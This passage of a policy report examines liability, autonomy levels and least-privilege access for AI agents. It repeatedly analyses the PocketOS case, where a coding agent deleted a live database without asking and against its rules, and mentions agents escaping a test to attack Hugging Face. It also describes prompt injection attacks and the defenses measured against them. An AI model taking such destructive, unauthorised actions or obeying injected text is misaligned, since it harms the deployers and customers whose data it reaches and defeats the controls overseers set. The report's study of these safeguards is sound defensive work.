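The directive allows claims against many kinds of defendant but covers few kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and destroyed or corrupted data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes, and data used for professional purposes even if it was also used privately. Financial loss alone does not qualify. The student could recover the cost of restoring the photographs, and compensation for distress if Hungarian law allows it, but would have no material loss if a free backup existed.

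The directive may also not cover harm that an agent causes during its developer's own testing. A manufacturer is exempt if it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service (its first commercial use in the EU). This exemption could exclude an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, where a separate obstacle is that the victim was a company.

### When the new rules start

The directive covers products first placed on the EU market, or first put into commercial use there, on or after 9 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), an official correction from May 2026, changed the original "after 9 December" to "after 8 December" to include the 9th. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but an agent released earlier can come under the new rules if it is substantially modified. An update counts as a substantial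 modification if it changes what the agent does in an unforeseen way and raises the risk.

National parliaments must write the directive into national law by the same date, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage, and five with no known public progress, including Spain and Portugal. Slovakia has since finished, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), but Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania had not by late November. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reports that Germany's Bundestag passed its law in October.

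The delay matters because an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself in a claim against a private company. If a country misses the deadline, its old law still applies, although courts must interpret it in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively to cover the period of delay.

### What the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have added

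In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for negligence. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output. The plaintiff would still have had to prove the fault, that it was reasonably likely to have influenced the output, and that the output led to the damage. For high-risk AI systems, courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

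The proposal would have covered claims by businesses and claims against deployers, both of which the Product Liability Directive omits. But it would not have created new duties of care. For systems not classed as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. The Commission announced the withdrawal in early 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement.

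The agent incidents of 2026 have revived the question. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and cites harm during testing as part of the debate. The Parliament is split over new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The example doesn't quite support a new law, because product liability law already covers exploding chargers. The stronger case for one concerns careless deployers and injured businesses.

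### How Singapore divides the work

Singapore's framework for agents covers who should do what before anything goes wrong. IMDA suggests dividing the work among four groups inside an organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and test whether those protections can be broken. Users complete their training, follow the usage policies and report faults.

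One of IMDA's case studies describes a more specific division of responsibility at PwC Singapore, which uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case is responsible for whether the agents suit the purpose, a risk team advises on access and controls, the development team builds and monitors the system, and users must check each draft before using it. This makes a specific person or team responsible for every stage, though drafting a report is a much easier case than changing a live database.

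The EU has a comparable scheme for developers of general-purpose models. Its voluntary code of practice asks them to allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (DG CNECT, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). Assurance means checking that the other arrangements work. IMDA's illustration does not make any group responsible for this across the whole organisation.

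Outside the organisation, IMDA distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, makers of the finished system, deployers and end users. It wants deployers to use contracts to settle obligations on security, performance and data protection. They should also ask suppliers for limited-access keys and records of what the agent did. If a supplier cannot provide these, the deployer should look for an alternative or give the agent less to do.

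This advice is sensible, but it only assigns tasks and does not settle who pays for a failure. It also suits large organisations better than small ones. At PocketOS, one person might have belonged to all four groups, and each group could easily have overlooked a forgotten token.

### Contracts and indemnities

Companies can agree by contract who will bear a loss. The contract may cap what a supplier owes its customer, or include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal claims. If a deployer has to pay an injured customer $50,000 and has an indemnity from the agent's developer, it can recover that money from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the deployer still owes the customer the full amount.

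A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so an injured outsider, such as a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot, can ignore these arrangements. The EU directive also voids any term that limits its protection, even one the injured person signed. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. The company may give up this right against a small software firm that supplied a component, but doing so does not affect the injured person's claim.

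Contract terms often reflect bargaining power more than fault. Interface warns that deployers can end up with an unfair share of the legal burden because they negotiate from a weaker position. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and that the EU directive will not help them recover the money. Reed Smith advises companies to review their indemnity and recourse terms before the new rules start.

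### Placing the loss on the cheapest preventer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. This "cheapest cost avoider" will take a precaution whenever it costs less than the expected harm, which minimizes the combined cost of accidents and their prevention. Because the rule is meant to reduce future costs, it can place the loss on a party that deserves little blame.

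Suppose each of a hosting company's 10,000 customers could prevent accidental deletions by spending $100 a year on checking its tokens, or $1 million in total. The host could prevent them by adding a delay for $50,000. The host will add the delay if it bears the losses. If the customers bear them instead, many will forget to check, and those who remember will spend far more than necessary.

The main objection is that nobody may know beforehand who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway looks like the obvious choice because it added the delay within days. A month earlier, an observer might have chosen Anysphere, whose documentation, according to Crane, described guardrails that could stop destructive commands. The answer also depends on what precautions others have taken, since a delay adds little protection for a customer with a good recent backup elsewhere.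 And if courts decide who is responsible only after the harm occurs, each company can hope that they will choose a different one.

In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party is best placed to compare the costs of accidents and precautions and to act on the result. An agent's developer can see failures across thousands of customers, so it is well placed to fix recurring behaviour. A deployer knows which of its own systems are valuable and which access keys are unsecured. This suggests that, by default, the developer should be responsible for recurring behaviour and the deployer for failures to protect its systems and keys. A court could apply that division without identifying the single cheapest precaution, but it would not settle cases where both kinds of failure occurred together.

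Another approach is to pay the victim first and divide liability later. Interface describes how British law does this for self-driving vehicles, where an insurer compensates the victim and then recovers the money from the party responsible. It proposes a similar system for agents, with developers bearing more of the liability as users have less control. Victims would not have to wait for responsibility to be settled, but the insurer would still have to establish who was responsible to recover its money.

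### The PocketOS case, party by party

If the claims from the PocketOS deletion came before a California court, the first obstacle would be that California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. They made an exception in *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), where a restaurant lost business because a contractor was late with work on its premises. In 2019, however, the state's Supreme Court refused to compensate local businesses for income they lost after a huge gas leak. In any claim against Railway, Anysphere or Anthropic, the rental businesses would probably resemble the businesses affected by the gas leak, unless a court treated the deleted bookings as property.

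PocketOS dealt directly with at least Railway and Anysphere, so its claims against them would depend heavily on its contracts. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab discusses the contract terms.

The evidence of breach is strongest against Railway, since Abdelwahab concedes that only the dashboard delayed deletions. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". He also reports that the company had been promoting a way to connect agents to its service the day before, which makes it hard to argue that an agent's mistake was unforeseeable. California's rules of evidence would stop PocketOS from using Railway's later repair to prove negligence, but PocketOS could cite the dashboard's delay.

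The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* explains that even Railway's narrowest kind of token could delete volumes in its own environment. A token created to manage domains and restricted to the live environment could therefore have caused the same deletion. This weakens the argument Railway would make, that PocketOS should have chosen a narrower token. The public accounts don't establish which environment Crane's domain work required.

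A claim against Anysphere could rest on the guardrails it advertised. Crane also cites a Cursor team member who acknowledged, in December 2025, a critical bug in how a mode meant to restrict the agent was enforced. If the same weakness contributed to the April deletion, Anysphere had notice of it. But nobody has published the settings in force that afternoon, or shown whether the guardrails were designed to catch a deletion sent through a general-purpose web command.

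To hold Anthropic responsible, PocketOS would have to identify something that a careful model developer would have done differently and show that it would have prevented this command. The agent's list of the rules it broke doesn't establish either point. The relevant evidence would be Anthropic's test results for destructive actions and what it knew about earlier incidents, but the accounts of the deletion include neither.

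**PocketOS.** Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, so a careful customer could have learned this, even if the warning was as buried as he claims. If a jury found PocketOS 40% at fault, the company would recover $60,000 of a proven $100,000 loss. The rental businesses could claim against PocketOS under their service contracts, whose terms are also unknown. The data was eventually recovered, which reduces what anyone can claim but does not make up for the lost weekend.

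The user who set the task was probably working for PocketOS, so PocketOS would normally be responsible for any carelessness on their part. Crane has not explained who was supervising the agent or whether that person had a chance to stop the command.

Product liability would help very little. American courts generally exclude purely financial loss from strict product liability, and they still disagree about when software is a product. The new EU directive would not cover PocketOS's claim even if the same deletion happened in the EU in 2027, because PocketOS is a company and the bookings were professional data. Nor would it cover a traveller who arrived to find no car, because that loss would be purely financial.

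## How is an agent's autonomy classified, and what should follow from its level?

An autonomy level describes how much an AI agent does without human involvement. Researchers, companies and a Singapore government agency have proposed such levels, mostly so that more autonomous agents get stricter controls. Some also want the level to affect who pays for harm, since it seems unfair to blame a user who had no chance to supervise the agent. But the proposals measure different things, so the same agent can rank at the top of one scale and lower on another.

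Grading autonomy by level is older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. The best-known scale today is the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation, which runs from 0, where a human does all the driving, to 5, where the vehicle can drive itself in all conditions.

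### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades an agent by the role the agent leaves to its user, whoever made the request. The table applies the paper's five levels to an invented case in which a clerk uses an agent to pay a supplier's invoice.

| Level | User's role | How the invoice gets paid | How the clerk can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
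| 1 | Operator | The clerk checks the invoice and makes the payment. The agent finds the order or suggests an entry when asked. | The clerk makes every decision |
| 2 | Collaborator | They split the work. The agent matches the invoice to the order while the clerk checks the bank details. | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the process but asks for advice, for example on whether to pay in full when one box is missing. | Pause the agent, answer its questions and request changes |
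| 4 | Approver | The agent pays by itself, and stops only if it lacks a password or the sum exceeds $5,000. | Approve or reject what the agent submits |
| 5 | Observer | The agent pays the invoice and solves any problems alone. | Read the log, or switch the agent off |

All five agents could run on the same model with the same access to the company's bank account. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A very capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define partly by an agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and little agency.

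A consultant answers a level 3 agent's open questions, whereas an approver confirms or rejects an answer that a level 4 agent has already chosen. Level 4 therefore works only if the system can recognise which actions are important enough to need approval. A $900 invoice with newly changed bank details would not need approval under the $5,000 limit, although it might well be a fraud. Feng and colleagues list recognising such actions as an open problem, along with users who approve requests without reading them.

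### What other scales measure

Level numbers and names do not carry over from one scale to another. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one by Morris and colleagues in which the roles describe the AI. Their level 2 "consultant" is an AI that takes a substantive part only when a human calls on it, whereas Feng's level 3 consultant is a person whom a fairly independent agent asks for advice. A contract that required "consultant-level autonomy" could mean either.

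*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) grades agents by how much of the surrounding program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays the model's output. At the second, the output selects between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, the model chooses a tool and its inputs, and at the fourth it also decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest level, the model writes new code and runs it. A reviewer can find most of this in the program. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) uses a related method, scoring an agent's code for its potential impact and the oversight it allows.

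Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade each system separately from 0 to 5 on four properties: autonomy (the capacity to act without outside direction), efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity (how elaborate the agent's aims can be) and generality (the range of tasks it can do). AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only a simulated game, while Claude gets 3. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both autonomy and efficacy but only 2 for generality.

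Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade efficacy by combining the size of an agent's impact with the kind of environment it acts in: simulated, physical, or "mediated", where the agent affects the world through human intermediaries. A company's live database does not fit any of these well, because it is not a simulation and an agent can erase it without a human intermediary or any physical action. They acknowledge that the grid needs refinement and suggest adding speed and reversibility, both of which mattered in the PocketOS deletion.

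Singapore's official guidance, from IMDA, distinguishes an agent's autonomy from its access. IMDA uses "action-space" for the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and permissions. An agent's autonomy depends on how closely its instructions constrain it and how involved a human is. IMDA lists four degrees of human involvement, from reviewing every action to only observing. The list is adapted from Feng's scale but omits the consultant role.

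IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. More autonomy makes an agent less predictable, which raises the likelihood of an error. Access to sensitive data and the ability to make irreversible changes raise the impact. Access to external systems raises both, because it exposes the agent to attack and lets its mistakes spread. Considering likelihood and impact separately is more useful to a company than a single grade because it suggests what to change. Closer supervision mainly makes an error less likely, while narrower access limits the damage.

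### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents at the top of their scale. They examined research, product marketing, industry surveys and news articles, identified 14 values at stake, such as privacy and accuracy, and considered how giving the model more control affects each one. They conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control, and they are most concerned about safety.

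The top level could be worse than the one below it because of the security risks Mitchell and colleagues describe. At the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with outsiders. A top-level agent can write and run new code, which can open breaches its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and only people comparing separate warning systems discovered the error. They see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer agents that leave people some control.

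Some supporters of fully autonomous systems believe they could teach scientists about human intelligence and compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger. Mitchell and colleagues report these views but reply that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence.

Mitchell's paper classifies risks by reasoning and doesn't count accidents, so it supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy better than any claim about how steeply it rises. Its conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also hard to reconcile with its finding that agents become more helpful at every level. Feng and colleagues allow exceptions where a user's intervention would make the result worse, or where the agent works in a closed environment. The second exception depends on the environment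 really being closed, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Deciding which agents the argument covers is harder. *Defining AI Agents* repeats a view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but ordinary coding agents now routinely write and run code. Mitchell and colleagues' fuller definition adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". With that condition, their position rules out only agents that can exceed the limits their developers set, rather than most coding agents, which makes it narrower and much easier to defend.

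### Stronger controls and certificates

The simplest use of an autonomy level is to decide how closely to control an agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest periodic review for an agent that can automate only one task, and continuous monitoring with a means of override for a highly autonomous one. The drug company MSD, one of IMDA's case studies, uses its own five levels. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those at the middle levels get an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels get a review by the company's technology architects. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and will not enable higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

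Dayos, a software company in another of IMDA's case studies, grades tasks instead of agents. It scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and permissions.

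Grading by task allows one agent to have different levels for different tasks, but it relies on the agent staying within each task. The PocketOS agent's task might have qualified for a low-risk tier, but the deletion was not part of that task. Dayos's approach would therefore protect a company only if software also blocked the agent from taking higher-tier actions.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent and evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the body would test it privately. In one possible test, the agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches the required success rate, it counts as level 5. If not, the testers add approvals, then advice, and so on until it does.

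This test could expose an agent that is supposed to wait for approval but carries on without it. It might not reveal damage the agent did while completing a task, because the score measures success. A certificate would also not stay valid for long, because it covers a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, would invalidate it. The proposal allows faster renewal after minor updates, but somebody would still have to decide which updates are minor.

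### Self-driving cars as a precedent

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties responsibility to autonomy. It uses a pass-or-fail test rather than levels of autonomy, although Interface describes it as relying on levels. The test is whether a vehicle can travel autonomously, safely and legally in particular places and circumstances. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately if needed.

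A car that passes can have two kinds of self-driving feature. According to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a "user-in-charge" feature can drive for only part of a journey, so the car still needs a person who can take over. A car with a "no-user-in-charge" feature does not need one, but the government can require a licensed operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

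Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the test. The entity must be of good repute and have the money to meet its obligations. According to SCL's *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act*, it will probably be the company that develops the vehicle, or possibly its software supplier, not an individual user. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the government can suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation.

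The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself, with some exceptions. The protection does not cover matters such as the person's own condition or qualifications. When the car needs the person to take over, it must give them a warning they can perceive and enough time to respond. It must keep driving safely in the meantime and cope safely if they do nothing. The Act therefore does not require a person who has stopped watching to resume control instantly.

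The Act is still untested. The official text, updated to June 2026, marked the whole authorisation scheme as not yet in force.

### Should developers answer for more autonomous agents?

In *Levels of Autonomy*, Smakman, Soder and colleagues drew on the treatment of self-driving vehicles to propose a scale for AI agents, which Interface's policy brief develops. They argue that liability should follow control. At levels 1 to 3, the user is in charge of the agent and should generally answer for it. At levels 4 and 5, the user can do less to prevent harm, so more responsibility should move to developers, though the brief's summary starts this shift at level 3. At level 5, the agent might be dangerous enough to justify strict liability.

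The proposal is meant to change how developers design agents. If a level 5 agent brought more liability, a developer would have a reason to sell a level 3 or 4 agent with explicit control points, such as approval for payments. Interface argues that developers would have little incentive to build these controls if the law ignored autonomy.

Interface notes that users might exploit the rule by choosing the most autonomous agent available and then disclaiming responsibility. It therefore argues that users should keep a duty of care when they choose, deploy and oversee an agent. It adds that a car's user can rely on the government's authorisation, but nothing comparable exists for agents. Users therefore have more responsibility for choosing a suitable agent, and developers have more responsibility for explaining what it can do.

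Developers could exploit the rule too. A company could add an approval button, call its agent level 4, and blame a user who has to approve 200 actions a day. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A low level should reduce a developer's liability only if the user had the time and information to supervise.

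The comparison with cars is weakest on access. A car's maker largely determines what its self-driving feature can do, and the government specifies where drivers may use it. With an agent, the developer may set the level of autonomy while the deployer controls its access by supplying passwords and connecting databases. High autonomy is a good reason to move responsibility away from an individual user who cannot intervene, but some of that responsibility should go to the deployer.

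### What a level leaves out

An autonomy level applies to an agent as it is set up, not to the underlying model, and changing one setting can change the level. If the clerk turns off the approval request for large payments, the clerk goes from approver to observer, although the model and the bank account are the same. A developer's label therefore cannot establish how autonomous an agent was at the time of an accident, and an investigator would need to know which settings were in force.

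A high autonomy level does not always mean high risk. Suppose an unsupervised agent works in a sealed test environment and wastes $10 in one task out of 20. Its expected loss is 50 cents per task. A second agent needs approval for every action but can delete a live database worth $500,000. If its reviewer mistakenly approves a deletion once in 100,000 tasks, the expected loss is $5 per task, ten times as much. Similarly, Feng and colleagues argue that if a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to earn its own revenue, it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

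The best reply is that autonomy levels still establish who was supposed to be watching. If an agent pays the same invoice twice, a collaborator should be able to explain why they missed it. An approver can fairly ask whether the agent requested approval and what the request showed. An observer was not responsible for checking each payment, so the company has to justify running payments without a check. If the company recorded the level beforehand, it cannot easily claim afterwards that the clerk should have been watching.

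Responsibility can be divided clearly without five levels. The British Act does this with two kinds of feature and a clear rule for handing over control. An agent's deployer could get much of the same clarity by writing down, for each kind of action, whether a person must watch and whether that person can stop it.

### The PocketOS agent on two scales

An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes the PocketOS agent as autonomous, which leaves open whether anyone was supposed to supervise it. The agent's design seems closest to level 4 on Feng's scale. Its rules prohibited certain destructive commands unless the user asked for them, and according to Crane, Cursor's published advice emphasised human approval for privileged operations. But the agent deleted the volume without asking, so for that action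 the user was at most an observer, which is level 5. The approval settings, which are unpublished, might show which level applied.

On Mitchell's scale, the agent probably belongs at the top whatever those settings were. It wrote and ran a command to delete the volume, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that PocketOS or Anysphere had prepared a function for this. A general-purpose command line lets a model compose almost any instruction, so using one is closer to writing new code than to choosing from a list. The agent would rank one level lower if the command line were counted as a tool it already had.

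If Cursor had blocked the command until a person approved it, the agent would have dropped to level 4 on Feng's scale but stayed at the same level on Mitchell's. An investigator using Feng's scale would therefore look at the missing approval, and so at Anysphere's safeguards and PocketOS's settings. An investigator using Mitchell's would ask why a program that could write and run its own commands was working on a machine with a key to live data.

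Neither scale accounts for the key. Singapore's separate assessment of access would, but only if PocketOS had known what the key allowed. An assessment based on Crane's mistaken belief about the key would have recorded the agent as confined to a test environment and unable to delete customers' bookings.

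## How much access should an agent have?

An AI agent should have only the access that its current task requires. Security engineers call this rule least privilege, where a privilege is permission to do a particular thing, such as read a file or make a payment. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the rule in 1975 for every program and user. They argued that it limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to check when someone suspects misuse.

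### Why least privilege is harder with agents

The rule is easy to apply to a program that does the same job every day, but harder to apply to an agent, whose tasks are open-ended. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. Until the agent opens the email, nobody can tell that it will also need to read other messages and post a summary on Slack. Agents therefore usually have more access than any one task needs, as *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) points out.

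Agents also often work with a person's credentials, so the service cannot distinguish the agent from the person and lets it do everything the person can do. The opposite problem arises when an agent has more authority than whoever instructs it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of an agent that installs software updates and can change any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Security specialists call a program in this position a "confused deputy".

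Text that an agent reads can redirect it too. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as text, so it can mistake one for the other. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in an email, web page or document that an agent is likely to read. Alhindi recounts an attack on an agent that was reading public comments on GitHub, a site where programmers store code. One comment contained an instruction to copy data from private projects to a public page. The agent followed it, and was able to because its token covered every project.

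Language models are not reliable enough to limit their own access. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on ordinary requests combined with prompt injections. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against one type of agent and 79.05% of the time against another type that planned before acting. The more capable models tended to be more vulnerable because they were better at following complex instructions. The attacks were carefully crafted, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong, but they are a good reason to enforce limits in software outside the model. IMDA likewise advises companies to block an agent from calling a tool rather than rely on instructions in its prompt.

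### Designing an agent's access step by step

If a company wants an agent to pay its suppliers, a sound design would combine the official guidance with software that controls the agent's permissions, like that described in *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026).

1. The company gives the agent its own identity instead of a clerk's login. IMDA recommends an identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the company should keep a registry of its agents and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it.
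2. A named person delegates the permission, and the company records who did. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk who cannot open payroll records cannot open them to an agent either.
3. The permission covers one task and lasts a short time. In AgentCap's sample rules for a bank account, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. The agent can get it only if it already has permission to check the balance.
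4. A separate program checks each tool call against the permission before the call reaches the tool. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that if a company checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an approval that is out of date. Frequent checks need not be slow, since each one that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao timed typically took less than a fifth of a millisecond.
5. The company revokes the permission when the task ends or something goes wrong. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused or abnormal call. After two such calls the score is 0.39 and the agent can no longer change anything. After three it is 0.27 and the agent loses all access.

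When a supervising agent passes part of its work to a worker agent, AgentCap prevents the worker's permission from exceeding the supervisor's. If the supervisor's permission allows *b* calls until time *e*, with *d* further handovers, the worker's permission must cover the same action on the same resource, with limits *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*. The chain of handovers must end because *d* falls each time.

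### Applying the design to PocketOS

Under this design, the PocketOS agent would have had its own key, which a named engineer had limited to the test environment for the length of the task. Crane's token would have allowed only changes to web domains and would have expired soon after the domain work.

Limiting Crane's token would have stopped the deletion. The agent could still have found the token and sent the same command, but Railway would have refused it. Railway already offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single environment. A token limited to the test environment could not have deleted the live data. But if the domain work required access to the live environment, a narrower token might not have helped, for the reason The Daily WTF gave. PocketOS could also have removed the token after each use. Abdelwahab describes a Railway connection for agents that uses short-lived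 tokens, stores none on the user's machine, and lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach.

Checking each tool call would also have worked if the check had covered the command line. A program that checked only tools built specifically for Railway would have missed the agent's general-purpose web command. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the easiest version of their system to install has a similar weakness, because it cannot control tools built into the agent. PocketOS would have had to restrict which outside services the agent's machine could contact.

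None of the other steps would have been enough. The command that Abdelwahab published used a bearer token, which works for anyone who has it. A separate identity for the agent would have helped only if Railway had also checked who was presenting the token. The rule against delegating more authority than one has would have made no difference, since Crane had the authority to delete the database. Revocation would have come too late because the agent needed only one command.

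### What official guidance recommends

The Australian Signals Directorate illustrates the risks of excessive privilege with an invented procurement agent. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits all the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent appears to have done everything.

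The organisation's motive is the most realistic part of this example, because broad access saves staff from dealing with refused requests and the harm appears only when something goes wrong. The agencies also warn of "scope creep", where an agent has more access than its function needs, such as a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings, not just its user's. They want fresh credentials for high-impact actions and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

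IMDA agrees on most of this but is more open about the limits of existing identity systems. Most of these systems assign fixed permissions to a single person, so they work badly for an agent that serves several people with different permissions or creates further agents to help it. IMDA therefore offers its advice on identity as interim practice while the industry develops better systems. The drug company MSD addresses part of the problem by letting an agent that comes with a supplier's software act only within that supplier's platform by default.

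In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still developing its guidance. In February, a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed a project on agent identity and authorization. The project would adapt existing identity systems to agents, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* reports that NIST plans to demonstrate the controls in a laboratory with commercially available technology and then publish a practical guide. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the summary of a talk planned for 10 November on NIST's next steps.

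### Two justifications for limiting access

Limits on access cap the damage an agent can do, whatever the cause. If an agent's permission allows one payment of up to $500, it can lose at most $500 under that permission, whether because of an attack, a software bug or a misread invoice. This partly answers Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines, because a deployer who cannot predict what an agent will do can still control what it can reach.

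The cap is only as reliable as the software that enforces it. Alhindi therefore ran agents on seL4, a small operating system core of about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers have machine-checked proofs that a program running on it can change only what its permissions cover. But the proofs apply only to particular configurations, and Alhindi's prototype did not use one of them.

Permissions can also show who granted a power. If each one names a person, an agent and a task, an investigator knows whom to ask why the agent could delete a database. Crane's claim that PocketOS never gave the agent access would then be easy to check. But a signed permission does not prove that the signer understood it, and Crane misunderstood what the token allowed.

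### Do the limits work in tests?

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office and banking tasks while reading text that contains prompt injections. Researchers measure how many attacks succeed and how many of the user's tasks the agent still completes.

Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the to-do list example, the rules at first allow only a search for that email. Later they allow Slack messages, but only to the user's own account. If another email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, Progent blocks the resulting call because no rule allows it. A separate logic program checks whether each proposed change would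 widen the agent's access. Only changes that would widen it need approval, and these made up 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests.

CaMeL, a 2025 design, uses two models instead. One receives only the user's request and writes a program that fixes which tools the agent can call. The other reads untrusted material but cannot call any tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends this design to teams of agents as multi-CaMeL.

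| System | Test | Successful attacks, without and with limits | Tasks completed during attacks, without and with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, by Shi and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
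| Agents on seL4, by Alhindi | AgentDojo banking and Slack tasks, GPT-4o mini | 48% → 7% | 46% → 43% |
| Multi-CaMeL, by Peters-Gill and colleagues | A multi-agent version of AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0% | Some loss, smaller with stronger models |

Attacks succeeded far less often in every test, although the rows are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differ. Progent's result is stronger than it looks, because Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change that widened access, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the changes, no attacks succeeded.

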